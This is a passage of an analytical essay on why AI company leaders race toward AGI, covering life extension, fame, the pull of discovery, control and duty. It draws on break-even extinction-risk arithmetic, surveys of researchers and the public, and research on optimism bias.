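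Employees had been pressing for this. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned that week and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who grasped the stakes.

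None of this proves that builders aren't hurrying AGI for the sake of their own lives, because a selfish builder in good health should want a slowdown too. An American man in his early forties, as Altman and Amodei are, has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying in the next year. If a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by even half a percentage point, it improves his own odds of a very long life. As in Bostrom's model, only the old, the gravely ill and people who expect little from safety research have a selfish reason to refuse a slowdown. The September statements therefore fit a builder who wants to live for centuries about as well as they fit one who cares mostly about other people.

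The companies also give up little by making these statements. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and that the industry may be giving up only a little of its enormous expected wealth. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise they would be seen as making "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules designed to protect the companies that asked for them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote in a post on X quoted by Axios that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

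Amodei made one commitment that did not depend on his rivals. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This is better evidence of sincerity than the essay alone, because evaluators can embarrass the company. Musk's record is a reason to be cautious about statements alone. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, then announced xAI that July.

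### Talk of cures as advertising

Amodei wrote in the 2024 essay that he had said little about AI's benefits because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. He also disliked leaders who talk about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Both of his 2026 essays on pacing nevertheless open with the benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this frustrating and complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

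An AI company can use both the benefits and the warnings to sell itself. In the November clip, Amodei also predicts that the company that "gets the risks right" will have "the license to operate" because society will trust it to deliver the cures. Reece found this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach he had seen, but suspected that too much gloom would make people distrust every AI company. Quartz read the January essay as a positioning statement in which Amodei presented Anthropic, itself in the AI race, as the only company worrying aloud. Amodei gave Axios the 38-page essay before he published it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

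AI companies also have a commercial reason to pursue cures. Amodei told Big Technology that a model with a graduate's knowledge of biochemistry would be worth more to a drug company such as Pfizer than to an ordinary chatbot user, and that this gave Anthropic a stronger incentive to keep improving its models. He made a more practical pitch to investors, telling them that Anthropic could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. Talk of cures could also attract staff, particularly scientists who could earn a great deal elsewhere and want a better reason to choose an AI company.

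He may still be sincere, since a person can believe something that is also good for business. But a speech about cancer is weak evidence by itself of what drives the speaker. Choices that came before the commercial incentive, such as Amodei's move into biology, are stronger evidence, and so are choices that cost the speaker a lot, such as Altman's investment in Retro.

### A motive people may hide

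People on internet forums about AI sometimes suspect that the wish to survive influences AGI's builders much more than anyone admits. They suspect that builders want to balance caution and speed so that AGI arrives just in time to save themselves and their families. This preference would not be unusual if Bostrom's defenders are right about how little most people weigh future generations. It also wouldn't set people against one another, because those now alive would mostly live or die together.

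Supporters of this idea think people hide the motive because others would judge them for it. One says they met suspicion or hostility when they raised it at gatherings of people worried about AI, and thinks listeners probably found it sociopathic. People may also hide it from themselves and sincerely believe they want AGI for humanity's sake. If so, some of the disagreement about pausing AI may be about how much of the future to risk to benefit people alive today.

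Supporters of the theory that personal stakes make builders accept more risk concede that there is little direct evidence for it. Many of the loudest enthusiasts for faster AI write under pseudonyms, so they could admit to wanting to live forever without hurting their reputations. They rarely give it as their main reason, which counts against the theory. Its defenders reply that actions matter more than words, and point to Altman and Nectome. But if defenders treat both a builder's talk of living longer and a builder's denial of wanting to as confirmation, nothing a builder says could count against the theory.

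Builders' conduct could better test whether fear of death drives the race. If it does, older people should generally want to go faster than younger ones. Kurzweil, at 78, fits this pattern, but Hinton is the same age and left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI. Two people can't settle the question, and both have other reasons for their views.

If doctors learned to reverse ageing before AGI arrived, builders' reactions would be a more telling test of their motives. By Bostrom's reasoning, selfish people should then become far more patient, and at least one forum contributor has proposed funding longevity research for that reason. Builders who kept racing would have to be racing for something other than longer life.

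## What builders have said about legacy, discovery and being there

A builder may also want AGI for reasons that have little to do with long life or wealth: a place in history, the discovery itself, or the chance to see it happen. These wishes, which critics often lump together as ego, change the break-even risk in different ways because a catastrophe would destroy some of these rewards and not others.

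### Three wishes in the formula

If a person's gain *G* from AGI is 1 and their loss *L* from a catastrophe is 4, their break-even risk is 20%. Now suppose they have one more wish, and fulfilling it is worth another 1 to them.

If a builder wants lasting fame, only *G* rises, because extinction would leave nobody to remember them. A builder who is already famous also has a reputation to lose, which raises *L* and brings the break-even risk back down. If a catastrophe left survivors, they would remember the builder for causing it.

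Someone who wants to make the discovery gets their reward when the system first works, perhaps before anybody knows whether it is safe. Someone who wants to witness AGI gets theirs when it arrives, even if it turns out badly. Both wishes add to *G* and offset part of *L*.

| Extra wish, worth 1 | *G* | *L* | Break-even risk | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% | |
| Lasting fame | 2 | 4 | 33% | A rival gets there first, or nobody survives |
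| Making the discovery | 2 | 3 | 40% | A rival gets there first |
| Witnessing AGI | 2 | 3 | 40% | The person dies before it arrives |

The 40% figures are probably too high, since someone who dies a week after the discovery has had little time to enjoy it. But the difference between wanting to witness AGI and wanting fame matters for people who want either very strongly. If witnessing AGI were worth 4 to this person, they would want AGI built even if it were certain to kill everyone. If fame were worth 4, their break-even risk would be 56%, and no amount of fame could raise it to 100%.

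The wish for fame is more dangerous in a race than in a choice between launching now and never launching. If a rival is about to launch at a 10% risk, the person in the table who wants fame would rather launch first at any risk up to 25%. Without that wish, the same person would launch first only if they could do it more safely than the rival.

A person who only wants to make the discovery also hates being beaten, but has no reason to hurry once the system works in the laboratory. They should be happy with the brief pause before deployment that Bostrom recommends, or a much longer one. A 55-year-old who wants to witness AGI has only about a 1% chance of missing it if it is delayed by a year.

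### Musk on being there

Musk has stated the wish to witness AGI most plainly. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

This could mean that he would choose a bad AGI over none, in which case witnessing it is worth a great deal to him. It could also be a consolation, meaning that if AGI is coming anyway, he would rather be around for it than miss it. The word "reconciled" fits the second reading better, and on that reading the remark doesn't indicate how much risk he would accept. He gave no figure, and he was speaking off the cuff at a product launch. Hetzner attributes xAI's haste to a different motive, writing that Musk had put speed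 ahead of safety in his zeal to catch and overtake Altman.

Hinton has joked in the opposite direction. Galchen reported in The New Yorker that in January 2024, when he was 76, he told students at the University of Chicago "I timed my life perfectly", because he would die before the end. Both men take the danger seriously, but if either meant what he said, they have different preferences about being there for it.

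### The pull of discovery

New Savanna (2015) quotes a New Yorker article in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. At a security hearing in 1954, the lawyer Roger Robb questioned Oppenheimer about his work on nuclear weapons. In the version of his reply in *Four Quotes on Transformative Technology*, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked.

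Hinton's remark is not evidence that he would have gambled with extinction. He also told Bostrom that he expected no AI before 2070, when he would have been 122, so the harm seemed remote while he could enjoy the research immediately. A scientist can also enjoy years of discoveries about neural networks without anyone ever building AGI.

Hinton had stopped quoting Oppenheimer by the time he left Google in 2023, according to a news report excerpted in *'The Godfather of AI' Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. He probably finds the work as fascinating as ever, but his view of the danger has changed.

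Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023 when he wrote *Should GPT exist?*, where he named "curiosity and wonder" as a central reason for wanting systems like GPT to exist. He defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

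The figure is the risk he would accept for knowledge alone. By the break-even rule, he values all those answers at about one forty-ninth of what a catastrophe would destroy. If the loss were only the 40 years that Bostrom's average person has left, the answers would be worth about ten months of life. He also said he would not want them if the whole human race were wiped out immediately afterwards, so his curiosity differs from the wish to witness AGI whatever the consequences.

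He imagined that an AI clever enough to be terrifying might also prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A proof made with AI arrived in November 2026. That part of the benefit came without a catastrophe, so only the questions that are still unanswered can justify further risk.

Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said so, but then put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at around 2% also. He thought it about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

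At a 2% risk, curiosity alone would only just justify building AI by Aaronson's own standard, so his argument depends heavily on the hope that AI could save humanity. If AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, getting the answers adds almost no risk. A commenter on the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the danger below about 30%, which would make Aaronson's position inconsistent with his own limit. The two disagree about the probability but could have the same Faust parameter.

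### Control and credit at OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private messages public. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its mission. The messages contain much about control and money and very little about fame.

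In the autumn of 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the billions they needed. Musk wanted to run it and own most of it. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared he would end up with absolute control of AGI. They reminded him that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had also said he hated the job.

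They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. The email is better evidence than anything the founders told the court, because they wrote it more than six years before the lawsuit and criticised themselves as well as the others. However, OpenAI published it to discredit Musk.

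Other records from that autumn suggest more ordinary motives. According to OpenAI, Musk said he did not care about shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman asked in his diary "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and worried that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' "ability to choose". NDTV's *'Glorious Leader?' OpenAI Co-Founder's Diary To Play Key Role In Musk Trial* quotes another line, in which he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick.

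The most literal remark about legacy comes from Altman's testimony at the trial in May 2026. He said that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and that Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also says that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. An email Musk wrote at the time supports the account of what he claimed to want. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he proposed a board of perhaps 16 on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

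The trial did not settle whose account of the motives was right. After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the substance of his complaint, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The wish for control affects the break-even risk in the same way as the wish for fame, because extinction would leave nothing to control. Brockman made this point in a January 2018 email to Musk about OpenAI's strategy: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. A person who wants fame or control and thinks clearly about extinction should agree with him, so the danger comes from people who want to win and have persuaded themselves that the risk is small.

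### How outsiders read these motives

Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning. In his response to Amodei's January 2026 essay, he writes that Amodei is highly motivated to press ahead, "probably more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives", and that high intelligence does not protect people from such reasoning. He bases this mainly on the essay's last paragraph, in which he thinks Amodei casts himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

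The paragraph is weak evidence for that. Although its tone is grand and it ends with a warning that there is no time to lose, Amodei credits humanity in general with the courage to get through, and says he has seen that courage in other people. Häggström was also writing months before September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. That call doesn't refute Häggström, because Anthropic would keep its place in the race if every company slowed down.

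Bostrom mentions glory in a footnote, without naming anyone, but leaves it out of his models. That is sensible when he is working out what would be best for eight billion people, since few of them could become famous for building AGI. Ignoring glory is less safe when considering the handful of people who will decide when to launch.

Commenters on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' emails posted on LessWrong, have made similar guesses. One thinks that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it much better than anyone else. The commenter expects them to start their own projects and rarely consider joining and improving someone else's. Musk fits this pattern, since he founded xAI after leaving OpenAI, but so would someone who honestly thought every existing project was unsafe. Another commenter thinks the founders do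 care about humanity and that people tend to believe whatever suits them. All of these are interpretations, and outsiders can't check them against what the builders privately want.

### The builders' own account

Builders usually describe their motive as duty. They argue that if AGI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to get there first. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

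Musk gave the jury a similar account. According to Fortune's report of his testimony, he traced OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for siding with humans against machines. His emails from the time are consistent with this. In February 2016 he told Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

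The argument can be sound when, for example, a careless rival would launch at a 30% risk and a careful company could launch at 20%. The careful company then lowers the risk for everyone by launching first, though it would be better still if nobody launched. But the argument depends on each builder's judgement of the others, and builders tend to judge themselves kindly. Musk feared that Hassabis would become a dictator with AGI, and by 2017 Sutskever and Brockman feared the same of Musk. Fortune reported that Altman told the court OpenAI's founders thought no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial* recounts that when an interviewer asked Altman whether he trusted himself with that power, he called for "a robust governance system" and conceded that OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire him but that in practice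 this "didn't quite work".

Duty and the wish for credit can also coexist. Altman's 2015 plan was to build "the first general AI" for the good of the world. In February 2023 he texted Musk, who had been attacking OpenAI in public, "you're my hero", thanked him for making OpenAI possible, and said their work had kept Google and everyone else from gaining sole control of AGI (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Altman evidently thought Musk would care about the credit as well as the result.

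Altman's first email proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", and the original Manhattan Project shows how people can keep feeling a duty to do something after the reason for it has gone. The MIT Press Reader's *The Bitter Aftertaste of "Technical Sweetness"* explains that most of the scientists joined because they feared the Nazis would build a bomb first, and that once at Los Alamos they concentrated on making the weapon work rather than on whether it was a good idea. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

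They may have stayed because of the war with Japan as well as the appeal of the problem. That appeal was not universal. Lise Meitner, a leading nuclear physicist who had fled the Nazis, refused to work on the bomb at all, according to an essay in Scientific American. AI's builders would face Rotblat's choice if their rivals verifiably stopped, which has not happened.

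## Surveys of what researchers and the public value and would accept

If ordinary people also care little about the far future and would gladly live for centuries, builders who feel that way are unusual only in being able to act on it. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who run AI companies about this, but psychologists and pollsters have asked AI researchers and the public related questions. The answers can be compared with builders' public record.

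### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a thought experiment of Parfit's. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second and one that kills everybody as worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the step from no deaths to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Anyone who thinks the second step is worse finds extinction "uniquely bad", presumably because it also destroys the future.

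Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. Some participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and others read that this future would also be better than today in every way. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | 1,251 Britons | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students |
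|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| A long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These answers put a rough limit on *F*, the loss, in life-years, that each living person would suffer from extinction because they care about posterity. Suppose everyone has 40 years left and humanity recovers fully if 20% survive. Going from no deaths to 80% then loses 0.8 × 40 = 32 life-years per person, and going from 80% to 100% loses 8 + *F*. Someone who finds the second step worse must have an *F* above 24. Most people in the unprompted groups did not find it worse, and an *F* of 24 lowers Bostrom's break-even risk only from 97% to 96%.

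But in both countries, a short reminder that humanity might have a long future doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. A low *F* may therefore depend more on what people happened to think about than on a settled preference. That explanation doesn't apply to builders who have thought about extinction for years. In a further sample, 71 people who work on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

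In the "wonderful future" version, the good future arrives as long as humanity survives, so we can't infer from it how people would judge AGI. A builder who thinks only AGI can bring such a future would count that future as part of the gain from AGI, and might accept more risk as a result.

The sterility version is close to the infertility test that Habryka proposed. Large majorities ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome, as he would expect. But most thought going from no sterility to 80% was worse than going from 80% to 100%. They may have been thinking more of the couples who want children than of the generations who would never exist.

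In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about human extinction within the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. So people recognise a duty to future generations when a researcher lists it, even if few apply it unprompted.

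### Whether people want much longer lives

For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew Research Center interviewed 2,012 American adults by telephone in March and April of that year, asking whether they would want treatments that slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those interviewed, 38% said they would and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought most other people would. Men were more likely than women to want the treatments (43% against 34%), and people under 50 were more likely than older people to want them (42% against 34%).

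Before mentioning such treatments, Pew asked how long people would like to live. The median answer was 90, about 11 years above American life expectancy at the time, and only 4% wanted to live past 120. Altman's stated aim of ten more healthy years is close to what a typical American wanted. For somebody with 40 years left, gaining 11 more would break even at a risk of about 22%.

A more recent poll got a very different answer. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong contributor describes paying an online polling company, whose terms of service forbid naming it, to question Americans from early 2025 onwards. When offered the chance to "live forever in perfect health and youth", with the freedom to change their minds later, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were unsure.

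Wording probably explains much of the gap. Pew did not promise good health or the choice to die sooner, and a respondent picturing a frail 120-year-old might well decline. Bostrom assumes that doctors can restore people to youthful health, so the 2025 question is closer to his scenario. With that wording, most Americans share some builders' hope for radical life extension.

Only 35% of respondents said extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, and another 35% said it should not. Only 27% favoured having their own bodies preserved for later revival, while 46% were opposed. Wealth for everyone was less popular than living forever. Just 51% thought the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked and live well while robots did the rest, and only 39% wanted everybody's income to rise tenfold.

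In Pew's 2013 survey, 39% of the Americans who wanted life-extending treatments expected the average person to live to 120 by 2050, compared with 16% of those who did not want them. The difference could come from wishful thinking or from people taking more interest in a treatment they already think likely, and Pew's figures can't separate the two.

### What AI researchers expect and how fast they want to go

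The best-known survey of researchers' estimates of the danger is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led it, and 2,778 researchers responded in 2023. Each respondent who estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" saw one of three wordings of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
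|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely to do so than AI advances overall. Yet the group asked specifically about loss of control gave higher estimates. Naming a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine, and differences of a few percentage points between surveys may mean nothing.

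In another question, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, and one in ten gave at least 25%. The 10% to 25% estimates that several builders have given in public are high for the field but not extraordinary. At least in public, builders don't rate the danger lower than the typical AI researcher does.

Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked which rate of global progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 38% chose faster than in 2023, 35% chose slower and 27% chose the same. The question specified that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so those who chose faster had reasons other than beating a rival. They may have wanted AI's benefits sooner, or thought that speed had little effect on the danger.

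These answers are three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon" (comment on AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025).

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think it is misleading to ask researchers for such probabilities. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. These answers are compatible with the earlier median of 5%, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something already happening.

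Of the 4,260 researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They therefore seem to disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. It is unclear from the surveys whether researchers value the same benefits more or expect bigger ones.

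About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). This pattern is consistent with builders both fearing AGI and hurrying towards it, though the researchers who want speed may not be the same ones who worry about extinction.

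O'Donovan and colleagues report that in an older survey, 77% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said they would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The members were not asked what balance they would accept.

All these figures depend on who chooses to answer. Only 7.6% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted started the survey, and more than three quarters of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations, not companies. People who already think about AI risk can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before attending an event at Harvard. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. In Epoch AI's *How well did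 forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of a group of AI forecasters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance.

Some researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey regretted it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled AI experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A LessWrong contributor asked 38 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in late 2024 what the letters AGI stand for, and only 63% knew.

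### What the public thinks of the trade

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed the public about a choice similar to the one AI's builders face. The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the results. Interviewers described "Superhuman AI" as AI that exceeds the best people at almost all intellectual work, then asked whether particular benefits were good reasons to develop it and whether particular risks were good reasons not to.

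Of the respondents, 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build it and 22% a bad one, while 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to build it. Among people who knew most about what AI can already do, 55% accepted the first reason and 79% the second. Among those who knew least, 55% accepted the first and 48% the second.

Curing diseases is the promise builders make most often, and 83% of adults said it was a good reason to develop "Expert-level AI", which only matches skilled people. But 64% said companies should never develop Superhuman AI, or should do so only once it is shown to be safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted it developed through normal business or as quickly as possible.

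In the LessWrong contributor's polls, 66% of Americans said they would live forever, but only 6% thought building superintelligence was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. So at most about one in eleven of those who would live forever support building it. Wanting a very long life evidently doesn't lead most people to favour the technology that might provide it. They may doubt that AI would deliver it, think the danger is too great, or care more than Bostrom's model assumes about what else they might lose.

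Some respondents may not have believed in the scenario. In mid-2025, only 25% of the LessWrong contributor's respondents thought AGI would ever be possible, and about six months later the share was 35%. Yet 67% of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected companies to develop Superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette had just told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, which probably made it seem more plausible.

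Questions about pace get more consistent answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 19% of adults surveyed in February think the pace is about right and 2% think it is too slow. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found 22% content with the pace and 1% wanting it faster. However, someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly does not necessarily have a low break-even risk. A selfish person in Bostrom's timing model could accept a 19% chance of extinction and still want to wait several years.

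Worry about extinction also affects people's politics less than one might expect. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### Separating estimates from values

Older people have less life to lose and, on Bostrom's reasoning, more reason to want AGI soon, so it can help to compare survey answers by age. YouGov found in 2023 that 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups differed less about how likely extinction was, so much of the gap in concern seems to come from what they stand to lose.

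The polls on pace don't clearly show that older people want faster AI development for their own benefit. In the 2026 YouGov poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to think the pace about right (28% against 18%). The people most willing to let companies develop Superhuman AI in 2025 also tended to be young, and two thirds were men. In a Fox News poll, voters over 65 were more willing than those under 30 to support rapid development. But the question gave keeping ahead of countries such as China as the reason for speed, so older voters may have been responding to national rivalry. Older Americans were also less interested in living to 120 in Pew's survey, which may offset the urgency of having less time left.

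In Fox's poll, mothers were more likely to want a slower pace and fathers to want to forge ahead. Being a parent doesn't push everyone towards caution, though the poll can't show what the same people would have said without children. None of these pollsters compared the AI views of people who want a much longer life with the views of people who don't, which would test the effect of that hope more directly.

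Of the groups in these polls, people who work in AI and machine learning are the closest to the builders. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of them supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. However, even more of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some evidently supported both. Bryson Gillette doesn't give the size of this group and warns that the margin of error is larger for subgroups. The group might also include anyone from senior researchers to people who label data.

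Other researchers have asked about probability and value separately. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated possible developments over the next ten years on scales from negative to positive. They thought it unlikely that AI would decide about people's deaths (−33%) and likely that it would supervise their private lives (+56%), but disliked the two almost equally (−51% each). People can therefore rate how bad an outcome is separately from how likely it is. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks people how likely AI is to cause extinction within a decade or two, how serious that would be, and whether AI progress should speed up, slow down or stop. The probability slider moves in steps of 1%, so it can't distinguish the 0.28% limit in Growiec and Prettner's model from no risk. It also starts at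 zero, where a careless respondent could leave it.

Coleman and colleagues came closest to asking for both a risk estimate and a threshold, but their questions were about extinction from any cause. They asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median American estimate was 5% and the median threshold was 30%. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

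Those thresholds are not break-even risks, because participants were offered nothing in return for the risk. Someone might refuse to accept a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing and still put health care ahead of preventing extinction. For 71% of the Americans, the threshold was higher than their own estimate of extinction risk. Yet 63% of the same sample agreed that reducing that risk should be the very highest priority, so at least a third of them must have contradicted themselves.

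In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it did not significantly change how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and needs such as health care and education. If stated thresholds have so little effect on choices, asking builders for their break-even risk might not reveal when they would stop.

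## Experiments and patient studies on whether hope distorts judgement

A builder who honestly reports a p(doom) may still have arrived at the number partly by hoping. Surveys can't show whether hope affected the estimate, because people's expectations can match their wishes for other reasons. Before the American election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. In their review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out that wishing may not explain such figures. The same facts can make voters like a candidate and expect him to win, or voters may come to prefer whoever seems likely to win. Similarly, people who expect AI to go well have more reason to join an AI company than people who expect a catastrophe. To show that a wish caused a belief, researchers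 need to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

### Why a little too much hope might pay

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, offer a theory of why people might come to believe what they hope. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads to worse decisions that make them less happy later. In their theory, people end up with the beliefs that give them the highest average happiness over their lives.

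Suppose each percentage point of excess optimism about a cure for ageing gives a person 1 unit of pleasure, but *x* points lead to bad decisions that take away 0.05*x*² units. This person does best by being ten points too hopeful, gaining 10 units and losing 5. At 20 points, the losses cancel all 20 units of pleasure.

These numbers are invented, but the reason for the pattern is general. A tiny error in a belief does almost no harm, since saving £99 a month is nearly as good as saving the ideal £100, but even the first point of optimism adds pleasure. Some optimism therefore usually makes people better off, and the bias is larger when they have more happiness to hope for. If the cure meant twice as much to the person in the example, the best bias would be 20 points instead of ten.

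On this theory, a strong hope affects the break-even rule in two ways. It raises *G*, which is a difference in preference, and it makes the good outcome seem more likely, which is biased estimation. Someone with an unusually strong wish to live for centuries should therefore also be unusually likely to overestimate the chance of a good outcome.

Hope distorts a person's judgement less when an error would hurt that person. A builder who thinks that rivals will build AGI anyway loses little by underrating the danger, because more caution from him would change little. A builder who controls the launch has more reason to be accurate, since an error could kill him too. But the risk of other people's deaths restrains his bias only as far as he cares about them.

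Brunnermeier and Parker also show that people may buy gambles that lose money on average but offer a small chance of a huge prize, as lottery tickets do, because owning a ticket lets them dream of winning. Their proof applies if utility has no ceiling, so it fits Jones's log utility better than his γ of 2. In their model, people can't believe in impossible outcomes, so someone without a ticket can't dream of winning, and a builder could overestimate the odds of a cure for ageing only if a cure were possible.

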